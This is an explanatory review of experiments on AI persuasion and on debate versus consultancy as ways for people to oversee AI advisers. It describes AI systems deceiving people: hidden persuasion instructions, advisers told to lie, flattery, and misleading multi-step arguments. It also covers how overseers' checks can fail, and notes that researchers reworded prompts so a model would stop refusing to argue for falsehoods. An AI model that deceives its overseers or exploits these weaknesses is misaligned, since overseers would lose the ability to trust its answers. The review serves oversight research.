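All of these participants had agreed to take part in a study and read what an AI wrote to them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much of the persuasive effect remains in ordinary use. They built a chatbot with web search and other common features, and 3,160 Americans used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Everyone else used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

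One open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden persuasion, which moved them by 0.034. The researchers estimate that support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 21 percentage points with the open conversation and 1 point with the hidden persuasion.

The hidden arguments had few chances to work because the chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations. 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect, which was still only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations among people who did see the chatbot argue its side. The sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation, and users had not asked to discuss the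 subject. Part of the gap between the two effects may also reflect fading, since the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately.

The same researchers had earlier paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had similar hidden instructions to present social media favourably to some of them. These instructions shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Hidden persuasion can therefore work reasonably well when a person spends a whole conversation on the subject.

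Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracy. Hackenburg and colleagues agree in their 2026 paper that 14-minute conversations are hard to reproduce outside paid studies, but they show that AI can change what people do with real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a control conversation, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. The stakes were low, though, and about four and a half months later neither group gave detectably more when offered another bonus.

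The two teams disagree more about how often people will have conversations with an AI than about how persuasive those conversations are. An overseer has to have them, because her job is to question the adviser about its answer and read the replies closely. She is much closer to a participant in the paid experiments than to an everyday user, so the small effect of hidden persuasion should not reassure her much. That effect is more relevant to her other work, where an AI might slip an opinion into its help with a task.

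## AI advisers arguing for right and wrong answers

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments with questions that have known answers, and the adviser sometimes argued for the wrong one.

### Puzzles with an assigned answer

The researchers wrote 30 puzzles with two possible answers each, half of them about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general facts. In one, participants had to say which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forwards. It also moves forwards, because the heavier air piles up at the back. The puzzles were hard enough that participants in the first experiment got 49% right on their own, about what they would get by guessing.

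Participants answered all the puzzles, rated their confidence in each answer, and then discussed five of the puzzles with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which was told to persuade them of an assigned answer and allowed to lie. Participants knew only that the adviser might not always be correct. Conversations could last up to five minutes, but in the first experiment they averaged just over one minute and about six messages.

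In the first four conversations, the adviser built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always contradicted the judge's initial answer.

| Experiment | Did judges learn the right answer after each round? | Adviser | Final question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | GPT-4.5 | One the judge was unsure about |
| 2 | No | GPT-4.5 | One the judge was unsure about |
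| 3 | Half of them did | GPT-4.5, or a one-line hint | The one she was surest about and had right |
| 4 | Yes | GPT-5, or another participant | One she was sure about, rightly or wrongly |

The acceptance rates below cover only disagreements, so a judge who accepted the adviser's answer had to give up her own.

### What conversation added to a bare hint

In the final round of Experiment 3, the adviser argued against correct answers that judges were 95% sure of on average, and conversation misled more judges than the hint did. In the opening rounds without feedback, however, judges' balanced accuracy was 66.5% with conversation and 46.5% with hints. With conversation, they accepted 81% of true answers and 48% of false ones, compared with 25% and 32% with hints.

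Conversation raised acceptance of true answers by 56 percentage points and of false ones by 16. At those rates, it makes judges more accurate overall if the adviser is right in more than about 22% of disagreements (0.16 / (0.56 + 0.16)).

At the break-even threshold, a judge would be right 58% of the time with either the conversation or the hint, but 78% of the time if she kept her own answer. The threshold therefore seems more favourable to conversation than it is, because it leaves out the options of ignoring the adviser or always giving in.

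| Adviser is right in | Conversation | Hint | Judge keeps her own answer | Judge always gives in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of disagreements | 58% | 59% | 80% | 20% |
| 40% | 64% | 51% | 60% | 40% |
| 50% | 66.5% | 46.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 69% | 42% | 40% | 60% |
| 80% | 75% | 34% | 20% | 80% |

At these rates, conversation is the best of the four options when the adviser is right in roughly 37% to 73% of disagreements. That is still a wide range, and it includes the cases where a judge has the least idea whom to believe.

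### How much of the advantage survives

The calculation depends on an exploratory analysis with a serious flaw. In Experiment 3, each adviser was either right in all four opening rounds or wrong in all four, so judges may have responded to the adviser's reliability as well as to the answer.

The first round avoids this problem because the adviser has no track record yet. In that round, judges in the no-feedback groups accepted 65% of true answers and 59% of false ones in conversation, a balanced accuracy of only 53%. In the groups that would later receive feedback, judges accepted 74% of true answers and 61% of false ones with conversation, and 32% and 29% with hints. Balanced accuracy was about 56% with conversation and 51% with hints, a five-point lead for conversation, compared with twenty points across all the opening rounds. Each of these rates comes from a few dozen conversations at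 most, so the true lead could be larger or zero.

Jones and colleagues also pooled the rounds from all four experiments in which truth did not depend on the adviser's record. In first rounds, judges accepted 82% of the AI advisers' true answers and 60% of their false ones, for a balanced accuracy of 61%. In final rounds, they accepted 81% of true answers and 78% of false ones, and balanced accuracy was barely above chance.

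The judges' confidence probably explains much of the difference. They felt sure about the first-round questions but unsure about many of the final ones. Judges who rated their confidence at 50 out of 100 accepted true and false answers about equally often, at 83% and 82%. For judges at 90 out of 100, the rates were 77% and 60%. The advantage for true answers came almost entirely from judges who were confidently right and kept their answers. Judges who were confidently wrong gave up their answers nearly as easily as unsure judges did.

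In Experiment 1, the final questions were the ones judges felt least sure about, and the researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was right. Judges accepted 76% of true answers and 82% of false ones, a balanced accuracy of 47%, which was slightly lower than before the conversation. Overseers are most likely to consult an AI on questions they feel unsure about. Feeling sure is not a reliable safeguard either, because 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

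Judges who said they had studied a field did better on its puzzles but were no harder to persuade. Judges who scored higher on a questionnaire about enjoying effortful thinking were harder to persuade. The AI persuaded judges more often when it flattered them, even when the flattery came in its opening message, but the researchers did not vary flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference.

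Some of the truth advantage also came from advisers abandoning their assigned answer. The AI did this in 8% of the conversations in which it argued for a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which it argued for the true one. Almost half of these concessions came from one puzzle, in which a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. The AI had to argue that the jar was half full on day 5, when the correct answer was day 9. Without the 12 conceded conversations in the pooled data, acceptance of false answers rises from 71% to 73%, and the truth advantage is no longer quite statistically significant (p = 0.053). Excluding them may be too strict, since some judges may have prompted the concession with a good objection. But GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, so an overseer can't expect newer models to concede when they argue for a false answer.

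Even if the truth advantage were well established, the experiments could not show that back-and-forth caused it, because the hint used for comparison gave no reasons. A single written argument might have helped judges separate true answers from false ones just as well, or better, but the experiments didn't test one and had no yoked control.

### Human advisers persuaded less but misled less

Experiment 4 offers the cleanest comparison because the researchers planned the test of a truth advantage in advance and randomly assigned true and false answers in the final round. Some judges talked to GPT-5, and others talked to a fellow participant given the same instructions as GPT-5.

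Across all rounds, judges ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and with the human adviser's answer 65% of the time. In the final round, judges accepted 78% of the true answers GPT-5 argued for and 63% of the false ones. With human advisers, they accepted 65% of true answers and 33% of false ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of true answers accepted and false answers rejected, was therefore 57.5% with GPT-5 and 66% with human advisers.

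If human and AI advisers were right equally often, switching from the human to the AI would gain 13 points on true answers and lose 30 on false ones. The AI would be the better adviser only if it were right in more than about 70% of disagreements. In practice, an honest AI may well be right more often than the person it replaces, which would lower that threshold.

Human advisers' advantage when arguing for true answers was statistically significant, but the difference between human and AI advisers was not (p = 0.27). In the first round, human advisers did only slightly better with true answers (51%) than with false ones (43%), though that comparison covers only 56 conversations.

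Human advisers had answered the puzzles themselves beforehand, so the researchers could check what they had believed. Advisers who had to argue against their own first answer persuaded 74% of judges when the assigned answer was true and 26% when it was false. Advisers who argued for their own first answer persuaded 56% when it was true and 43% when it was false. People may find it hard to argue convincingly for something they correctly believe to be false. GPT-5 seems to have had much less trouble with this, since it persuaded judges of false answers more than twice as often as the human advisers who argued against their own first answer.

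### Why trust followed reliability only with feedback

In Experiment 1, judges learned the right answer after every round. By the end, the adviser that had always been right persuaded 95% of them, the one that had been right half the time persuaded 80%, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. In Experiment 2, judges never learned the right answers, and the three advisers persuaded 90%, 88% and 89%, respectively. In Experiment 3, which assigned feedback at random, the same pattern appeared in conversations.

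| Final round of Experiment 3, adviser argues for a false answer | Always right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% misled | 21% misled |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

To learn whether an adviser is reliable, a judge has to compare the advice with the truth. If she is never told the correct answer, she can compare the advice only with her own opinion, which the conversation may have changed. She will probably remember a false answer as good advice if the adviser talked her into it, and if she wasn't persuaded, she can't tell which of them was right.

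Judges without feedback kept their own answers fairly often when the adviser disagreed. In the opening rounds of Experiment 2, the always-wrong adviser won 53% of disagreements and the always-right one 83%. Yet in the final round, judges trusted both equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. When asked afterwards, however, judges said that the always-wrong adviser had made more incorrect statements.

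In older experiments, people had learned to distrust bad advisers without any feedback. Participants in Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) estimated the dates of historical events with the help of an adviser's estimates. Anyone who knows roughly when the US Constitution was written can tell that an adviser who dates it to 1450 doesn't know the answer. Mistakes aren't this obvious when there are only two options, and an AI can argue that an implausible-looking answer is right.

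People may also judge an adviser by how confidently he agrees with them. Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) found that this can work without feedback. This method helps only if the judge is usually right. Jones and colleagues chose opening questions that each judge had answered correctly half the time, and had the adviser agree with her half the time, so she could learn nothing from his agreement. An overseer whose own answers are little better than guesses has the same problem.

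Feedback mostly lowered judges' trust in bad advisers, because trust was high from the start. In Experiment 4, GPT-5 won 83% of disagreements in the first round, before judges knew anything about its reliability. After a perfect record, it won 90%, an increase that could be due to chance. The hints also lost influence when feedback showed they were wrong, so judges may have learned how often a source was right without forming anything like a relationship with it.

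Feedback only partly protects judges, though. In Experiment 1, the adviser still persuaded 61% of judges who had seen proof of four errors in a row. These judges thought it about equally likely that the adviser was mistaken and that it had orders to mislead them. Feedback also helps an adviser that is honest at first and lies later. In Experiment 3, when feedback had confirmed the adviser's first four answers, 67% of judges gave up a right answer they had been very sure of, compared with 38% when they had no feedback. So if an overseer tests an AI on questions with known answers, the AI must not be able to recognise those questions.

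### A quiz with money at stake

Participants in these experiments earned nothing extra for being right, which may have made them easier to persuade. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) instead paid quiz takers for correct answers and human advisers for successful persuasion. Each quiz had ten two-choice questions, including trivia and short-term forecasts. Some quiz takers answered alone, and others chatted about each question with a human adviser or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the right answer about half the time. A follow-up study used DeepSeek v3 and partly different questions.

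| Adviser | Accuracy alone | With an adviser arguing for the right answer | With an adviser arguing for the wrong answer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 70.7% |

With an adviser that was right half the time, quiz takers did no better than they would have alone. Claude's true arguments raised their scores by 12.2 points and its false ones lowered them by 15.1, so its advice would help overall only if it were right in more than 55% of cases. For DeepSeek, the threshold is 68%.

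These results are compatible with the disagreements in Experiment 3, though they look worse for conversation. People who worked alone got about 70% of the questions right. Claude's true arguments corrected a net 41% of their errors, while its false arguments turned a net 22% of their right answers wrong. People were therefore easier to move when they were wrong than when they were right, which favored the truth, but they still lost accuracy overall because they had more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. If a judge is right 70% of the time and her adviser 50%, the adviser will be right in only 30% of their disagreements, and she would do better to ignore it.

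The quiz takers also became more resistant to Claude's false answers, whose success rate fell by about 1.6 points per question. The success rate of its true answers did not clearly change, and human advisers lost no influence. In an exploratory analysis, judges who had confidently rejected one of Claude's false answers accepted its later answers 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The questions may explain why these judges learned to distrust the AI when those in Experiment 2 did not. One was about the longest river in South America, with the Amazon and the invented "Oiticica" as answers. A judge who knows the answer can catch a dishonest adviser unaided, and an overseer may be able to do the same if some of her questions fall within her expertise.

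Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while the human advisers wrote 14. It also used words such as "definitely" and "completely" more often, which statistically accounted for part of its lead. Liu and colleagues did not test written arguments without a conversation, so they can't show whether the same sentences would have worked as well that way.

### Explanations that nobody meant as persuasion

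An AI can increase trust in wrong answers without trying to win an argument. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, the dashboard and the chat assistants only explained a prediction the AI had already made. Besides the dashboard and GPT-4 groups, one group saw the prediction without an explanation and two used scripted chat assistants. One of the scripted assistants also drew attention to the factors the participant had used in her own first decision. The acceptance rates in the table are approximations calculated from the reported averages.

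| Group | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 76% | 70% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 85% | 29% |
| Scripted chat | 90% | 87% | 23% |
| Scripted chat about the person's own reasons | 85% | 85% | 26% |
| GPT-4 chat | 87% | 93% | 11% |

People's independence dropped most when they were given explanations. The scripted chats did not clearly differ from the dashboard, and only free conversation with GPT-4 made people significantly less likely to stand by a right answer. Because the dashboard was also interactive, the experiment can't show how a fixed text would have compared.

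People who talked to GPT-4 also understood the AI less well. To measure this, He and colleagues asked participants which three features of an application mattered most and compared their answers with the features that had driven the AI's prediction. The GPT-4 group did worse than the other groups that received explanations. The researchers suspect that a fluent conversation makes people feel they understand a system when they don't.

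Fluency may do this even without much of a conversation. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, asked whether a conversational style by itself makes people trust what a chatbot tells them. According to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, 477 people each sent one prompt from a prepared list to what they thought was a new AI health assistant. It replied with false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer, in either a more conversational or a less conversational style. People found the more conversational version more credible. Because each person sent only one ready-made prompt, the effect can't have come from a long exchange or from replies to their personal doubts.

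The experiment also varied whether people could check the answer. Some saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button that checked the evidence before they could continue, some could click it if they wished, and some had no such option. The icon alone did not help. Trust fell only among people who clicked. Nearly half of those who could choose whether to click did so, but they may already have been more suspicious, so it is hard to tell how much the optional button itself lowered their trust.

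Every answer in the experiment was false, so the results can't show whether checking would also have reduced people's trust in true answers. A check that reports real evidence shouldn't reduce it, but a button that only reminds people to be suspicious could make them less likely to accept any answer, true or false. The lesson for an overseer is to make the check part of the procedure and to take its evidence from a source the adviser doesn't control.

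## One AI expert or two opposing ones

A judge can check an AI's statements only if she knows which ones need checking, and she can't look up a fact she has never heard of. A second AI could help if it knows as much as the first and argues against the first one's answer. AI safety researchers have tested this idea by comparing a protocol with one expert to a protocol with two opposing experts.

In *consultancy*, the judge deals with one adviser:

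1. She sees a question and two possible answers, one of them right.
2. The experimenter assigns one of the answers to the adviser, usually at random. The judge knows which answer he is defending but not whether it is the right one.
3. He argues for it, she asks questions, and he replies. This goes on for a fixed number of rounds or until she has heard enough.
4. She chooses an answer and says how confident she is.

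In *debate*, a second adviser defends the other answer. The two usually write their opening arguments without seeing each other's, then respond in later rounds. The judge can question both debaters in some versions and only reads their arguments in others. One debater always defends the right answer, so the judge's accuracy is the share of debates that this debater wins.

Consultancy resembles the way people use AI now. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a consultancy judge.

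### What an opponent can add

Suppose the question is whether a ship's captain fled out of cowardice. A dishonest consultant quotes the passage in which the captain runs for the lifeboat but leaves out an earlier one in which an admiral orders him to leave. The judge can ask whether the captain was afraid or whether anyone stayed behind, but she has no particular reason to ask about an admiral's order. An opponent who has read the story can quote the missing passage.

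The opponent gives this judge information to check claims against, much as the case file helped Hartwig's interrogators catch liars by giving them facts the suspects didn't expect them to know. If the opponent lets a claim pass despite having every reason to attack it, the judge also has some evidence that the claim is true.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI, assuming that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is wrong for some kinds of questions, a second adviser may only give the judge two persuasive stories to choose from.

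### The first experiments

Bowman and colleagues (2022) tested a simpler setup than debate, in which people without expert knowledge chatted with one unreliable language model before answering questions. They did better than they did unaided, and better than the model did alone. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compares this setup to *open consultancy*, in which the adviser argues for the answer it prefers. Nobody told Bowman's model to defend false answers, so the experiment shows that people can benefit from an adviser that makes mistakes, but not that they can resist one that tries to mislead them.

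Parrish and colleagues tested debate in two experiments the same year and found no significant benefit. People argued for opposing answers to questions about a story, and judges could look at the story for 90 seconds. Judges could not question the debaters, who each made one argument in the first experiment and could add one rebuttal in the second.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, changed three things at once. Their judges never saw the story, could question both debaters, and decided for themselves when to stop. Nineteen people took turns as advisers and judges, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. The stories were science fiction, so general knowledge hardly helped. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotations that the software marked as genuine. A consultant had twice the space,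 so the maximum text per round was the same in both protocols.

| Advisers | Judges right in debate | Judges right in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 84% of 154 | 74% of 96 |
| GPT-4 | 78% of 87 | 80% of 76 |

With human advisers, debate was significantly more accurate (p = 0.04). It also took fewer rounds, averaging 2.7 instead of 4. With GPT-4, there was no detectable difference.

Consultancy was less accurate with skilled human consultants than with GPT-4, which was poor at arguing for false answers. Judges accepted GPT-4's answer 74% of the time when it was true and only 13% of the time when it was false. They accepted human consultants' false answers 40% of the time, which implies that they accepted roughly 88% of the true ones. Acceptance was therefore about 14 points higher with humans for true answers, but 27 points higher for false ones.

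Consultancy also left judges overconfident. The researchers scored judges by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, which heavily punishes confident mistakes, with a small deduction for each extra round. A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. Judges averaged −1.24 in human consultancies and −0.89 in human debates. The deduction accounts for most of the consultancy judges' shortfall below −1, but even without it they would have scored no better than by always answering 50%. They were right three times out of four, but their confident mistakes cancelled the benefit.

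### Where the judges went wrong

Michael and colleagues read the human sessions in which the judge had chosen the wrong answer, about 25 for each protocol. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge had not managed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opponent should prevent this failure by supplying the evidence without being asked.

The failed debates had other causes. In 46% of them, the honest debater left out important evidence from the story, and in 38% the judge missed a clear argument that the honest debater did make. When an honest debater overlooks something, the judge may take the silence as a sign that the opponent is right. In a third of the failed debates, the judge stopped after a single round or immediately after changing her mind, before anyone could answer the argument that had convinced her. Requiring one more round in such cases would take little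 extra effort.

Michael and colleagues expect debate to improve as debaters become more skilled, because a better honest debater would make fewer of these mistakes. But a better dishonest debater would also make fewer mistakes, and they acknowledge that he might find strategies their participants never discovered. Barnes and Christiano had already found one such strategy in 2020, when they ran debates about physics puzzles at OpenAI. A dishonest debater could build a long argument from many small steps, and his opponent would know that the conclusion was false but not be able to say which step was wrong. This was not a major problem in the debates about stories, where one quotation can often settle a question.

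### Was the result oversold?

In an online discussion of the paper, one critic argued that it presented a mediocre result as promising. The critic pointed out that only one accuracy comparison was significant, at p = 0.04, and suspected that academic incentives would have led to a favourable summary whatever the data showed.

The researchers replied that they had not corrected for multiple tests, but had planned the comparison between human debate and human consultancy as their main test. Their group had also published the two earlier experiments that found no benefit, which counts against the charge that they would praise any result. They added that each debate took about two hours of people's time, which kept the sample small, and that the debaters' only advantage over the judge was having read a story that takes half an hour to read. Two of the researchers had judged 36 of the human debates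 without error, which they took as a sign that more careful judges could do better than 84%.

The reply is a better answer to the accusation of spin than to the doubt about the evidence. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 21 points, rather than the ten measured. Without the 36 debates that the two authors judged, accuracy in debate falls to roughly 80%, although a fair comparison would also leave out any consultancies they judged. The researchers also didn't randomly assign sessions to the two protocols. They began collecting debates in February 2023 and added consultancy only in June, with a somewhat different group of people. On its own, the experiment is modest evidence for debate, so it matters whether other researchers found the same thing.

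### A test that failed for lack of good liars

A New York University team that included several of the same researchers wanted advisers who understood more than the judge, not just advisers who had read a story the judge hadn't. So they asked people who couldn't program to judge arguments about computer code. Each judge saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs. Language models argued for one output or for both, and the judge could also search the web.

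The team ran two pilots with five judges, each with ten debates and ten consultancies, and then gave up on the design. In a public postmortem, they explained that the models could not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions and made too many mistakes on both sides of harder ones. One question was about a program that counted the sentences beginning with the word "I". The input was "Hello world", so the right answer was 0. A consultant defending the answer 1 claimed that the text met the condition in an abstract, metaphorical sense, and the judge could tell this was wrong without knowing any code. Claude 3 Opus, the model in the second pilot, refused to help if its instructions hinted at lying, so the researchers had to remove every explicit request to mislead.

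The team did not count this as evidence against debate. They wanted to know whether an opponent protects judges from an adviser who can fool them, and judges did so well in consultancy that they needed little protection. Judges can score well in consultancy because they are good at judging or because the adviser is bad at lying, and the same caution applies to the GPT-4 results of Michael and colleagues. This is much less of a problem with newer models. GPT-5, for instance, never conceded in the puzzle experiments by Jones and colleagues.

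### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues chose COVID-19 because people have opinions about it, unlike an obscure science-fiction story. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the pandemic and 34 sceptics as judges. The judges rated claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. The judges gave a first answer, spent three rounds with one or two GPT-4o advisers they could question, and then answered again. There were 448 sessions with one adviser and 448 with two.

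| Judges | Consultancy, before and after | Debate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 61.4% and 60.0% | 63.2% and 70.1% |
| Mainstream views | 63.4% and 56.0% | 64.2% and 71.1% |
| Sceptical views | 59.3% and 64.3% | 62.0% and 69.0% |

Debate ended about ten points ahead of consultancy, the same lead as in the experiment with human debaters. For sceptics the lead was under five points and could be due to chance, as could the apparent difference between sceptics and others (p = 0.13). A later version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports a lead of 4 to 10 points across the two topics.

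In the detailed results, consultancy raised the share of judges who agreed with the consultant's answer from 61.9% to 83.9% when the answer was true, and from 39.1% to 62.6% when it was false. These increases of 22.0 and 23.5 percentage points are nearly equal, so the conversation persuaded judges but did little to help them tell true answers from false ones.

People with mainstream views were easier to mislead than sceptics. They ended up with the consultant's false answer 71% of the time, compared with 53% for sceptics. They abandoned a correct initial answer in 22.9% of their consultancies, but in only 8.6% of their debates.

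Debate also improved judges' calibration. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so judges' confidence was not very informative even after debate.

Judges read six speeches in a debate and three in a consultancy, so some of debate's benefit may have come from seeing more material. Michael and colleagues avoided this problem by giving consultants twice the space.

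### Reading a debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment with the most participants of these, 507 people who each judged one question. The questions were about technical subjects few people know well. One asked whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which it did, or only lost interest in researching them. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them. They balanced most groups so that about half the people began with a false belief about the general subject, such as that supersonic aircraft don't exist.

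The advisers were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. People in the consultancy group chatted live with one of them. Everyone else read a finished debate of three short turns per side, and some then discussed it in a chat room.

| Group | People | Right before | Right after the debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
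| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with two AIs | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but it probably overstates the benefit. That group happened to start well below chance, so it had more room to improve than the others, and its final score is not clearly better than guessing. A more reliable estimate comes from combining the three groups that answered the same question before and after reading a debate. Their 324 members went from about 48% right to 59%.

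Consultancy changed more minds than debate did. Of the 80 people who chatted with a consultant, 16 switched from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. Of the 92 who read a debate, 19 switched from wrong to right and only 4 from right to wrong. The consultancy group's confidence also rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, although its accuracy did not improve.

Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, because the group that answered a new question afterwards did about as well as the group that answered the same question. But 58.4% correct answers among 89 people could also result from guessing, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit carries over.

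### Panels of judges

When groups of people discussed the debate for three to ten minutes, their accuracy stayed the same, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. People who deliberated with two AIs also became more confident, and their small gain in accuracy could be due to chance. Neither result is surprising given the experiments on deliberation, since no one in these discussions could prove what American aviation policy had been in the 1970s.

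Voting looked better. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues sorted judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The judges in a group never met, so an overseer could get the same effect by sending one transcript to three people and collecting their answers separately. But most of the gain came from the debate, since individual judges were right about 59% of the time after reading one.

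The paper also reports a test in which AI judges, rather than people, discussed debates in panels of three. The researchers instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to start with a true or false belief. Judges who alone held the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while those who alone held the wrong answer abandoned it 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed, with rates of 18.7% and 25.8%. In an analysis that accounted for the judges' confidence, the difference among the identical copies could be chance (p = 0.22). The result is a weak reason to avoid panels made of copies of one model.

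### The opponent and the conversation

Most of these studies vary whether the judge has one adviser or two. They don't vary whether she can talk to them.

| Study | Consultancy | Debate | Judge's part in the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | 74% | 84% | Questioned both debaters |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | 60% | 70% | Questioned both debaters |
| Carro and colleagues, three groups combined | 49% | 59% | Read a finished text |

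In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges could question the single adviser but not the debaters, and they still did about ten points better with the debate. The lead was no larger in the two studies that let judges take part in the debate. This suggests that most of debate's advantage comes from having an opponent, and that judges can benefit without taking part. The evidence is indirect, because the three studies used different questions, advisers and judges. A yoked control, in which each silent judge reads a debate that another judge took part in, would test this directly.

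Experiments with AI judges have also had mixed results. Kenton and colleagues had weaker language models judge Gemini 1.5 Pro on nine sets of questions, from reading comprehension to mathematics. The judges asked questions in consultancy but only read the debates, and they were more accurate with debate on every set. But when the judges had the same material as the debaters, they did little or no better with debate than when answering alone.

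### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

Kenton and colleagues point out that consultancy is probably easy to beat, because the consultant has to defend a falsehood half the time. A commercial AI system may be right far more than half the time. If judges still accepted 83.9% of true answers and 62.6% of false ones, as in the COVID-19 experiment, their accuracy would depend on the consultant's reliability as follows:

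| Consultant is right in | Consultancy | Debate | Accept everything the consultant says |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of cases | 61% | 70% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 70% | 60% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 79% | 70% | 90% |

The objection is correct but incomplete. Consultancy does better than debate once the consultant is right in more than about 70% of cases, but accepting everything the consultant says happens to overtake both at almost the same point. Questioning a single consultant was therefore never clearly the best choice in this experiment. A judge would have done better to believe a consultant she knew to be reliable, and to hear a debate if she knew he was unreliable, but an overseer usually doesn't know how reliable the consultant is.

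In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to argue for, so it is never forced to defend a false one. Kenton and colleagues found that AI judges in this setup were equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges accepted it slightly less often if it was right and much less often if it was wrong. One of the researchers acknowledged in an online exchange that overall accuracy was nevertheless somewhat lower with an opponent. This is presumably because the adviser usually chose the right answer and the opponent then talked some judges out of it. An opponent can still be worth having, despite slightly lower average accuracy, if accepting a false answer does much more damage than rejecting a true one.

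*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also uses a consultancy in which the AI is not assigned a wrong answer to defend. A stronger model gives its own answer, and a weaker AI judge evaluates it with or without a critic. According to Carro and colleagues, debate helped in these experiments only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the experiments with hidden stories, the opponent had this advantage because he had read the text. A second copy of an AI may not have this advantage on a hard question, since it may make the same mistake as the first. Before relying on an AI opponent, an overseer should give it answers she knows are wrong and count how many it can refute.

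## Whether the judge's questions and extra rounds improve accuracy

Comparing debate with consultancy shows the effect of adding a second adviser, but not the effect of the judge's questions. Khan and colleagues tested both effects in one experiment, in which each judge could question the advisers in some cases and only read a finished transcript in others.

### Four ways to hear about a hidden story

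The advisers were copies of GPT-4-Turbo that had read a science-fiction story of roughly 5,000 words. The researchers chose questions that everyone had answered correctly after reading the story at leisure, but that fewer than half of people got right after 45 seconds with it. Each question came with the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

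Judges never saw the story, but software checked every quotation against it, highlighting exact matches in green and everything else in yellow. Each exchange had three rounds. Each of the two debaters could use 150 words per round and a consultant 300, so judges had at most 900 words to read in either protocol.

Twenty-one judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The researchers had picked these judges from 30 candidates for agreeing with the other judges and explaining their verdicts well, so they were probably more careful than average. When judges could ask questions, they had two chances to do so, after the first and second rounds.

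| Protocol | Who asked questions | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Static debate | Nobody | 88% |
| Interactive debate | The judge | 88% |
| Static consultancy | GPT-4-Turbo | 78%, both kinds of consultancy combined |
| Interactive consultancy | The judge | |

Judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters than when they only read the debate. Khan and colleagues were surprised by this, because judges can use questions to steer the debate towards whatever they are most unsure about.

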